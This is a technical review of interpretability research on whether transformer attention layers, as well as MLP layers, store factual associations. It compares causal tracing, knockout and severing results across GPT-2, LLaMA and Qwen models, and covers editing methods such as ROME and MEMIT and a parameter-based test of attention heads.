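# Do attention layers store facts, and what changes when attention and MLP weights are edited together?

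## What the two kinds of layer do, and what it means to store a fact

A language model such as GPT-2 stores facts it learns during training, in some form, in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing one of those facts by altering some of the weights without training the model again. These models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between the words of a text, and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) transform the information at each word separately. Most editing methods change only the MLP blocks, on the view that facts are stored there. Researchers disagree about whether attention blocks also store facts, and much of the disagreement is about what "store" means.

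### One prompt through the model

Researchers who study model editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, they give it the subject and relation as text and read its prediction for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle". When they added random noise to the tokens of the name, the probability fell to 0.001, so the prediction depends on the name and not just on the words "city of". The model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the last subject token. Many of the effects that researchers measure peak at the last subject token.

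The model first turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now usual picture of what happens next. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every block reads from it and adds its output back. For layer $l$:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the output of the attention block and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP block. Each block only adds to the vector, so the vector at any position is the starting vector plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. This lets a researcher replace one output and keep the others fixed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "of", into probabilities. Information about Seattle therefore has to reach "of", five tokens after the end of the name.

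Only attention can bring it there. In the scheme of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. Stacked over positions, these give

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Dividing the dot product by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. A mask blocks later positions, so "le" can draw on "Space" but not on "city". Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the output projection $W_O$ turns their joined outputs into $a_l$.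 *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

$W_O$ acts on each head's slice separately, so the block's output splits into a sum over heads. At position $i$, with vectors as columns:

$$a_i = \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the normalized vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight. The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's OV matrix. Queries and keys set where a head attends, and the OV matrix fixes what it writes once it attends there. Take a head at "of" that puts nearly all its weight on "le". If the vector at "le" already points to Seattle, a head that merely copies is enough. If that vector only identifies the Space Needle, the OV matrix has to do the conversion to Seattle itself, and then the fact is in the head.

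The MLP block is simpler:

$$m_l = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h)\big)$$

$W_{in}$ expands the vector (typically to four times its width), $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, $\gamma$ is a normalization and $W_{out}$ projects back down. In GPT-2 the MLP's input is the stream after the attention block has added to it, whereas in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, both blocks take the same vector as input and run in parallel. In both models the MLP works on one position at a time. At "le", its output can depend on the full name "Space Needle" only if an earlier attention step has moved information from "Space" and "Need" to that position.

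### Any matrix can act as a lookup table

In 1972, Kohonen and Anderson each described how a matrix can serve as a memory. Given input vectors $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and the outputs $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that should go with them, the goal is to find a matrix $W$ such that $Wk_i = v_i$. If the inputs have length one and are at right angles to each other, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ does this exactly, because multiplying it by $k_2$, for example, leaves only $v_2$. If the inputs overlap, or there are more inputs than dimensions, the lookup is generally only approximate, and the best matrix is the least-squares solution $W = VK^+$, where $V$ is the matrix of outputs and $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix of inputs. Overlap also means that writing a new pair can disturb old ones. The inputs are called memory keys and the outputs memory values, and they are unrelated to the keys and values in the attention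 formula.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had two reasons for applying this sort of view to MLP blocks. First, an MLP block has the same form as an earlier design, the neural memory, except that it lacks the softmax. Second, MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters ($8d^2$ per layer against $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the width of the stream), yet most analysis had focused on attention. They treated each hidden neuron as one memory, sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model, and had graduate students look at the 25 training texts that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every sampled neuron, such as military texts ending in "base" or "bases".

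This falls short of finding facts. In up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, a neuron's output vector favoured the word that actually came next in the text that activated the neuron most. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the feed-forward layer as a knowledge retrieval module.

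The editing methods take a coarser view and treat the whole of $W_{out}$ as one table. Its memory key is the full vector of hidden activations, and its memory value is the block's output. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) extends this key-value reading to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to $W_O$, with the joined head outputs as memory key and the attention block's output as memory value. Because the reading fits any such layer, it doesn't establish whether $W_O$ stores a particular fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. An MLP's memory key comes from a single position, while an attention block's mixes information from many, so it probably changes more with the surrounding text.

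### The 2022 hypothesis and the editors built on it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out the standard version of the view that MLPs store facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject, restores one internal activation and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. From the results, they proposed that factual associations are located in middle-layer MLP modules, specifically where these process the last subject token. On this account, the MLPs at "le" receive an encoding of the Space Needle and output its properties, including Seattle, and attention in high layers then copies the result to "of". They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well.

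Their editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) applies this by changing a single matrix, the $W_{out}$ of one middle layer. To store the new fact that the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, ROME runs the name through the model after several random prefixes and averages the hidden activations at "le" to get the memory key. It then searches for a memory value that makes the model predict Paris, with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME uses a closed-form formula to write the pair into the matrix while disturbing the existing entries as little as possible.

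ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which edits thousands at once and spreads each edit over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), with each layer contributing a roughly equal share. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits. According to the MEMIT paper, early attention layers help recall a fact by gathering the subject's name at its last token, and later ones read out what the MLPs have added, but neither method changes any attention weights.

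### How researchers score an edit

Four measures recur, under varying names.

| Measure | Question | After moving the Space Needle to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (efficacy) | Does the model give the new fact when asked? | "The Space Needle is in the city of" leads to Paris |
| Generalization (paraphrase score) | Does the new fact survive rewording? | "The Space Needle stands in" also leads to Paris |
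| Locality (specificity, neighborhood score) | Do other facts stay as they were? | Seattle's other landmarks stay in Seattle |
| Portability | Do facts that depend on the edited one follow? | The Space Needle is now in France |

An editing method can score very well on one measure while sharply lowering another. When Meng and colleagues tested edits on GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer reached 100% edit success but lowered the neighborhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. ROME also reached 100% edit success, and its neighborhood score was 75.4%.

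Those figures come from CounterFact, a test set built for the purpose. Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false fact to insert. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and includes two paraphrases, ten prompts about other institutions in Ankara and some open-ended prompts, such as one about the restaurants around the headquarters. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is a weak criterion because both can be improbable. The older set zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 entered service. There, an edit succeeds only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. However, zsRE's locality test is weak because it uses a randomly chosen unrelated question, while damage is most likely among close neighbours of the subject.

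Neither set measures portability directly, though edits will probably do poorly on it. As Meng and colleagues point out, ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris can still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

High scores can also overstate how well an edit worked. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while testing the later ones, so one mistake cannot lead to the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) instead let models generate answers in the ordinary way, and every method it tested did worse. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds negated statements and fact-checking questions, and concludes that even the best methods often rely on shortcuts instead of the new fact's meaning.

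### Three meanings of "attention stores a fact"

In the weakest sense, an attention block stores a fact if recall fails without the block. Researchers test this by intervening on a running model. They either set the block's output to zero (knockout) or hold the block at its corrupted values while restoring other activations (severing). A failure of recall in these tests is only weak evidence of storage, because no other component can move information from the token "le" to the token "of". Some attention would therefore be necessary even if the fact were stored elsewhere and attention only moved it.

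A stronger claim is that the attention weights themselves map the subject to the object. Supporting it requires taking a vector that identifies the Space Needle but does not yet encode Seattle, passing it through a head's OV matrix or through $W_O$, and finding Seattle in the output. This test needs controls because a head that copies any city name will also output Seattle if an MLP has already written Seattle into the residual stream.

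The prompt can also supply the object. If "A new guidebook places the Space Needle in Paris" comes before the test sentence, the model may well answer Paris. Knocking out the attention head that copied the word would then remove that answer, even if no weight links the Space Needle to Paris. So a test for facts in weights has to use prompts that leave the object out, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

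Finally, saying that attention layers store a fact can mean that changing their weights changes the fact. The evidence for this is an edit and its scores, but a successful edit does not show where the old fact was stored. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. At layer 6, the default, edit success and tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. They compared MLP layers only with each other, not with attention layers. Wang and Veitch found much the same among attention heads, though they studied truthful answering in general and not single facts. Optimized edits at 16 random heads often worked as well as edits at the 16 heads a probe had selected. When they edited one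 head at a time, five of the 24 heads they tried matched fine-tuning of the whole model.

The lookup-table formula for inserting a pair works on nearly any matrix, whatever the matrix held before. Editing attention weights can therefore be useful even if those weights never contained the fact, so a successful edit would not show that they did.

Liu and colleagues use all three meanings in one argument. They trace facts in Qwen2.5-7B and find that attention has strong effects at the subject's tokens in roughly the first five layers. They conclude that attention is as critical to storing knowledge as the MLPs are, and build an editor that writes to both. The tracing shows that early attention is needed, but the results would look much the same if early attention only gathered "Space" and "Need" at "le". Meng and colleagues had noticed a similar concentration in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX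 in 2022, and left two explanations open. Attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or the models, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, might have to collect the subject's name within a layer or two.

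## Tracing a fact through attention and MLP blocks

Liu and colleagues argue that attention layers store facts using causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used to argue that MLPs do. Researchers often use severing and knockout as well. The three procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attention block, so it matters what each one changes.

### The procedures on one prompt

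Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the researcher records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space", "Need" and "le" before the first layer. The model then continues as usual and normally loses the answer.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites one activation with its clean value. Later computations can use that clean value, but the rest of the name stays noisy.

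The indirect effect of the activation is the probability it wins back:

$$IE = P_{restored} - P_{corrupted}$$

The total effect, $P_{clean} - P_{corrupted}$, is normally the most that a restoration can recover. Some researchers divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery and models with different starting probabilities can be compared.

The researcher can overwrite the hidden state, which is the whole residual-stream vector at one position, or only what an attention block or an MLP block adds to it. A clean hidden state contains everything that earlier blocks have added at that position, so its effect can't be attributed to any one block. Restoring the output of a single block usually has little effect, so most studies restore a window of several adjacent layers at once.

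In severing, the researcher restores one clean activation in a corrupted run while holding other blocks at their corrupted values. If the restoration then stops helping, its effect must have depended on those blocks. Knockout doesn't use noise. The researcher runs the clean prompt, sets a block's output to zero and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

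| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | Total effect 0.70 |
| Corrupted, with the clean hidden state at "le" after layer 5 | 0.50 | Indirect effect 0.40 |
| The same, with later MLPs at "le" severed | 0.14 | Indirect effect falls to 0.04 |
| The same, with later attention at "le" severed | 0.46 | Indirect effect falls to 0.36 |
| Corrupted, with clean attention outputs at "le" in layers 0–4 | 0.31 | Indirect effect 0.21 |
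| Clean, with attention outputs at "le" zeroed in layers 0–4 | 0.25 | Probability falls by 0.55 |

The severing and knockout rows are consistent, even though attention looks unimportant in the first and very important in the second. By layer 5, early attention has already added its contribution to the vector at "le", so severing later attention blocks can't remove it.

### GPT-2 XL in 2022

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, predicted correctly. They repeated each corrupted run with ten noise samples. The correct object's average probability was 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

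Restoring one hidden state at the last subject token had an average indirect effect that peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. (According to an appendix, restoring a state there raised the probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of only about 6.5 points.) The 8.7-point effect is for the whole vector, including everything attention had already added. The peak was 6.6 points for MLP outputs alone and 1.6 points for attention outputs alone. These two figures come from restoring windows of ten layers, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect.

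Attention did have a large effect at the last token of the prompt, where a window centered on layer 32 raised the probability by about 8 points, to 16.5%. One would expect this if late attention copies the answer to the position where the model has to give it.

When Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state from one of the lowest layers and severed the MLPs at the same token, the restoration lost its effect. Restoring states from higher layers still had most of its effect. Severing attention produced no such pattern. So in the lowest layers of GPT-2 XL, attention has already acted on the vector at the last subject token, but the vector does not hold a usable answer until MLPs process it.

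Individual facts also vary a lot around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name, and some of the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media". For "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" contributed little to recalling that the company's headquarters are in Tokyo.

### Seventeen models and three conflicting measures

Later work found a different pattern in some models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models: five from the GPT family, three LLaMA models, five Qwen-2.5 models and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are Qwen or LLaMA models trained further on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly and focused on the last subject token.

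Under restoration, most GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers. The Qwen models also had large effects in the earliest attention layers. Three of the four DeepSeek models derive from Qwen and showed the same pattern, while the fourth derives from LLaMA and showed no clear attention effect. Further training therefore seems to preserve the pattern. Eight of the 17 models share a Qwen origin, so their results are not independent.

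The knockout experiment zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then moved this window through the model. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the large drop came from blocking early MLPs. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version, blocking early attention also caused a large drop.

However, the drop that Choe and colleagues measured was in how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, not in the probability of the right object. A token counted if its similarity to one of those words, according to a separate language model, was at least 0.7. This filter is rough, since "computer" and "laptop" pass at 0.71 while "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68. The count measures whether the model still produces words related to the subject, so a model that can no longer identify the subject would score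 badly regardless of where it stores its facts.

Severing layers gave the opposite result. Choe and colleagues first calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the effect is spread over layers. In the main Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was concentrated in the fourth layer. They then severed the layers where the effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

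| Model | Drop after severing MLP | Drop after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |

By this measure, attention matters almost four times as much in GPT-2 XL as in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which reverses the finding from restoration.

Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the structure of attention. When one route between tokens is blocked, information can still travel by another route, whereas an MLP processes each token separately and has no alternative route. They conclude that severing does not properly suppress attention and that knockout is more reliable.

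That may be part of the answer, but the two tests differ in other ways. The knockout inserts zeros across five layers and counts words related to the subject. The severing inserts corrupted values only in the layers where the effect is most concentrated, and it measures the probability of a particular object. Their explanation would be much stronger if a five-layer severing, scored on the right object, also removed most of the effect in Qwen.

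The model families are less uniform than the headline result suggests. GPT-2 Large had a substantial early attention effect under restoration, unlike the rest of its family. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear attention effect under restoration, but knocking out early attention impaired it substantially. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent knockout results. Choe and colleagues state in their main text that attention contributes more than MLPs in Qwen models, but in their appendix they describe the family's restoration results as a joint contribution from both.

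### Other traces of Qwen2.5-7B

A month after Choe and colleagues' study, Liu and colleagues published a trace of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts. They found an attention effect in about layers 1 to 5, at both the middle and last subject tokens, that fell sharply in later layers. MLP effects were strongest in the middle layers at the last subject token. The attention peak is unlikely to be an artefact of one metric, because it appeared in both the probability of the right answer and the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a common wrong one.

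Their interpretation goes further than their measurements. In the same passage they describe attention as a router that works early in processing and as a place where knowledge is stored, which are different claims. Their tracing analysis uses restoration but not the severing or knockout that produced the conflict in Choe and colleagues' results. The distinction matters in practice because their editor sets attention's share of each edit from the summed tracing effects.

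Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, independently traced the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They found a secondary contribution from early attention, but the main early site was in the MLPs, as it was in LLaMA-3-8B. They used a different set of facts and ten-layer windows for the separate blocks, so their results are not exactly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. Still, results from three groups now support an early attention effect in Qwen, though its size relative to the MLP effect is much less settled.

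Park and Jo also tested Dream, a masked diffusion model that fills in hidden words using context on both sides. Its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, and it showed the same secondary attention effect. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, did not show it. As with the DeepSeek distillations, the effect seems to come from the starting weights and survive further training, even when the training objective changes.

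### How early attention could matter without storing the fact

Attention may simply be combining the tokens of the name, since an MLP at "le" can't identify the building until information from "Space" and "Need" reaches that position.

Suppose that early attention only gathers the pieces of the name at "le", and that the MLPs supply Seattle. In the corrupted run, the gathered pieces are noisy, so the MLPs fail. Restoring the clean attention outputs at "le" gives the MLPs what they need for the lookup, and the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Knocking out early attention leaves the MLPs with little more than "le", so the model stops producing words related to the Space Needle. Both effects would be large even though no attention weight connects the Space Needle to Seattle.

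The small effect of severing attention also fits this explanation. If the restored hidden state comes from a layer after the severed attention block, it already contains the assembled name, and severing changes nothing. If it comes from an earlier layer, only "le" is clean and "Space" and "Need" are noisy, so the attention block would gather corrupted information from those tokens even without severing. Holding the block at its corrupted output should then make little difference. An MLP takes its input only from the clean state at "le", so severing it does much more damage.

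Name assembly therefore explains all of these results in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, including the conflict between measures. Storage in attention could also explain the restoration and knockout results. But if the attention block in the fourth layer converted an already identified subject at "le" into the object, severing that block should usually have caused a drop of more than 8.25%.

The 83.55% drop from severing the MLP supports the same conclusion. Most of the restored state's benefit depends on MLP processing, so early attention has probably not yet written the answer in a form the rest of the model can use. This evidence is indirect because the restored state includes more than the attention output.

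The later results don't support model depth, which Meng and colleagues suggested, as the main reason some models assemble the name so quickly. Choe and colleagues saw no clear attention effect at the last subject token in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, or GPT-2 Medium, which has 24. Qwen-2.5-14B has a strong early attention effect, even though it has 48 layers, the same number as GPT-2 XL. Qwen could still assemble the name quickly for another reason, such as its training.

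### Noise, windows and self-repair

The size of an effect also depends on the strength of the noise, which has nothing to do with where facts are stored. The noise usually has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the total effect became very small, leaving little to restore. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also describes the method as highly sensitive to noise strength, since a model can recover the right completion if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiments. A difference between GPT-2 and Qwen could therefore partly reflect how well each model tolerates the noise.

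The alternative to adding noise is to replace the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The peak MLP effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared with replacement.

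They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. As evidence, they show how noise changes attention in a separate task, where GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", that weight fell to 0.26, while "John" received 0.21. Noise can therefore change where heads attend as well as the information they receive, so a trace of attention may include some of that damage.

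Replacement only reveals components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If both subjects are landmarks, a component that signals that the answer is a city may not show up. This limitation is mostly an advantage for locating one fact, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable pair exists. They also recommend measuring the logit difference rather than probability, a choice that affects how special the last subject token seems. With replacement, the summed MLP effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference.

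Restoring a wide window of layers can also inflate the peak. Zhang and Nanda restored several MLP layers together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects from restoring each layer alone. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, or restoring the whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers.

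Windows also make an effect harder to locate. A ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, so if layer 4 alone had a strong effect, it would raise every plotted value from layer 0 to layer 8. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a more misleading case in LLaDA-8B. Ten-layer windows produced a second peak around layers 18 to 25, but no individual MLP layer in either peak had an effect above about 0.03 of the total. They concluded that the late peak was a sum of many small contributions, not a second retrieval site.

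Knockout avoids noise, but later parts of a model can compensate for the missing one, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was ablated during factual recall, another layer made up for part of the loss. A small drop after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that a block does nothing. Self-repair can also mask the effect of severing a single layer, which gives some support to Choe and colleagues' explanation.

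Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). Both attention and MLP blocks contribute to this reversal, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers.

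The next layer also adjusts its correction to the size of the previous contribution. Zeroing one layer therefore changes the next layer's output, and the measured loss combines both changes. Patrawala and colleagues found this effect in Qwen2 and Llama 3 but not in GPT-2. Equal knockouts may therefore not be comparable tests across these models, but these results don't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen this effect explains.

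### Separating assembly from storage

The most direct control would combine restoration with severing, by restoring only the clean early attention outputs at "le" while holding all the MLPs at "le" at their corrupted values. If attention weights convert the name into Seattle, this should still recover much of the answer. If attention only assembles the name, the recovery should disappear, because no MLP at "le" can act on the name.

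A failed recovery would not be conclusive, because corrupted MLP outputs could mask a correct answer from attention. A successful recovery could mean that attention had copied something an earlier MLP wrote. The test would be cleanest at the first attention block, before any MLP has run. Neither Choe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this combination for Qwen.

Another approach is to limit what attention can read, as Guo and colleagues did in LLaDA-8B. They masked out the subjects instead of adding noise. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 recovered 0.238 of the total effect, restoring MLPs 1 to 8 recovered 0.781, and restoring both recovered 0.943. They then restored layer-0 attention again, but allowed the subject tokens to attend to only one kind of token at a time.

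| What the subject tokens could attend to | Effect recovered | Share of the full layer-0 attention effect |
|---|---|---|
| The words that express the relation | 0.199 | 84% |
| Tokens within the subject | 0.049 | 21% |
| Only themselves | 0.008 | 3% |

In this model, early attention mostly brings the relation to the subject and, to a lesser extent, gathers the name. Bringing in the relation is a third job for early attention, besides storing facts and assembling names. Guo and colleagues conclude that the early MLPs then use the combined vector to look up the fact. The result doesn't directly apply to Qwen, where "le" cannot attend to the later words "is in the city of". It could apply when the relation comes first, as in "The city that contains the Space Needle is". The experiment's design is still useful, because researchers could repeat it in Qwen by letting "le" attend only to itself,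 only to the rest of the name, or only to words before the name.

A simpler variation adds noise to only part of the name. If "Space" and "Need" are corrupted and "le" is left clean, any recovery from restoring attention at "le" would have to involve information from the earlier tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting different tokens in the sentence-completion task exposed different heads, so the choice of which tokens to corrupt can be used to follow a particular piece of information.

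To test whether early attention effects come from combining the tokens of a long name, Choe and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts with single-token subjects (Appendix D), rewording the originals so that all the models gave the same predictions. The pattern remained: GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had their effects in early MLPs, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek version still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. They conclude that Qwen's reliance on early attention is a property of the model and not a by-product of long names.

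This is the best evidence against name assembly as the full explanation. However, the paper does not report how much Qwen's attention effect shrank when the subjects became shorter, so name assembly could still account for a good part of that effect. The paper also reports a larger effect at the token right after the subject in every model, and suggests that recall partly moves there when the subject has too few token positions.

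The test also does not establish that attention layers store the fact. A single-token subject can still attend to itself and to any words before it. When a researcher restores a clean attention output at a noisy token, that output may include a transformed copy of the token's own clean vector. Later MLPs could use this copy to identify the subject and supply the fact. In LLaDA, self-attention accounted for only 3% of the layer-0 effect, but Choe and colleagues did not isolate its contribution in Qwen.

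The same appendix identifies no single design feature that explains the models' different tracing patterns. All the models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging frequent character sequences. Their vocabularies range from 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 XL to 128,256 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 151,936 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. LLaMA's vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen's, but its tracing pattern is closer to GPT-2's.

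MLP width does not explain the pattern, because LLaMA-3.1-8B has wider MLPs (14,336 hidden units) than Qwen-2.5-1.5B (8,960) and still relies on them. Nor does the number of heads, since the Qwen models with the strong attention pattern range from 336 to 1,920 heads and GPT-2 XL falls within that range at 1,200. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads use the same keys and values, does not explain it either, because LLaMA and Qwen both use it. Choe and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from an interaction between these design choices and training, which they leave for further work.

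## Reading facts from the weights of attention heads

Tracing and knockout show what a model loses when an attention block fails, but not what the block's weights contain. A researcher can read those weights without running a prompt by multiplying a head's OV matrix by the vector for "France" and checking whether the result corresponds to "Paris".

### The OV-matrix test

Every token has two learned vectors. Its embedding $e$ is what the token puts into the residual stream before the first layer. Its unembedding $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises the token's score in the final prediction. Elhage and colleagues suggested placing a head's OV matrix between the two, which gives a score for any source token $s$ and target token $t$:

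$$M_{s,t} = u_t^\top\, W_O W_V\, e_s$$

A high score means that the head pushes the model towards $t$ when it attends to $s$. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned these scores into a measure for a whole relation. They collected $N$ pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), ranked the entire vocabulary by its score for each country, and counted how often the capital came in the top $k$:

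$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,t)} \mathbb{1}\big[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\big]$$

For most relations, they set $k$ to 10 in models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and to 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 130,000. A random ranking of 50,000 tokens would put the capital in the top 10 once in 5,000 tries.

The next table applies the test with $k=1$ to two heads. The scores are invented, and the vocabulary has only three capitals.

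| Input | Head A, from the embedding | Head B, from the embedding | Head B, after an MLP has added the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris 2.1, Cairo 0.3, Tokyo 0.4 | Paris 0.1, Cairo 0.2, Tokyo 0.0 | Paris 2.1, Cairo 0.2, Tokyo 0.0 |
| Egypt | Paris 0.2, Cairo 1.8, Tokyo 0.1 | Paris 0.1, Cairo 0.0, Tokyo 0.2 | Paris 0.1, Cairo 2.0, Tokyo 0.2 |
| Japan | Paris 0.9, Cairo 0.2, Tokyo 0.7 | Paris 0.3, Cairo 0.1, Tokyo 0.2 | Paris 0.3, Cairo 0.1, Tokyo 2.2 |
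| Score $\phi$ | 2/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

Head A converts two of the three countries into their capitals. Head B converts none, but it passes on any capital already in its input. Once an MLP has written "Paris" into the vector for France, head B scores higher than head A, even though head B's weights don't link any country to its capital. The result therefore depends on which vectors the researcher feeds in.

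The test is limited even with the right input. It covers only what a head writes, not where it attends, and it leaves out the head's bias terms. It can only detect relations between single tokens. It also assumes that the head reads and writes in directions that match the vocabulary, which is least likely to hold in early layers.

### Capitals in six models

Elhelo and Geva applied the test to 20 relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models. They had 32 to 45 country–capital pairs, depending on the tokenizer. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This is a low bar, since 7 of the 43 country–capital pairs are enough in GPT-2 XL, but the best heads scored far higher.

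To test whether the model uses these heads, the researchers gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is" and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last token.

| Model | Heads above 15% | Best head's score | Accuracy before and after removing top heads | Accuracy after removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60 | 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.00 (38 heads) | 0.86 |
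| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.00 (45 heads) | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.00 (75 heads) | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.22 (19 heads) | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.29 (118 heads) | 0.85 |

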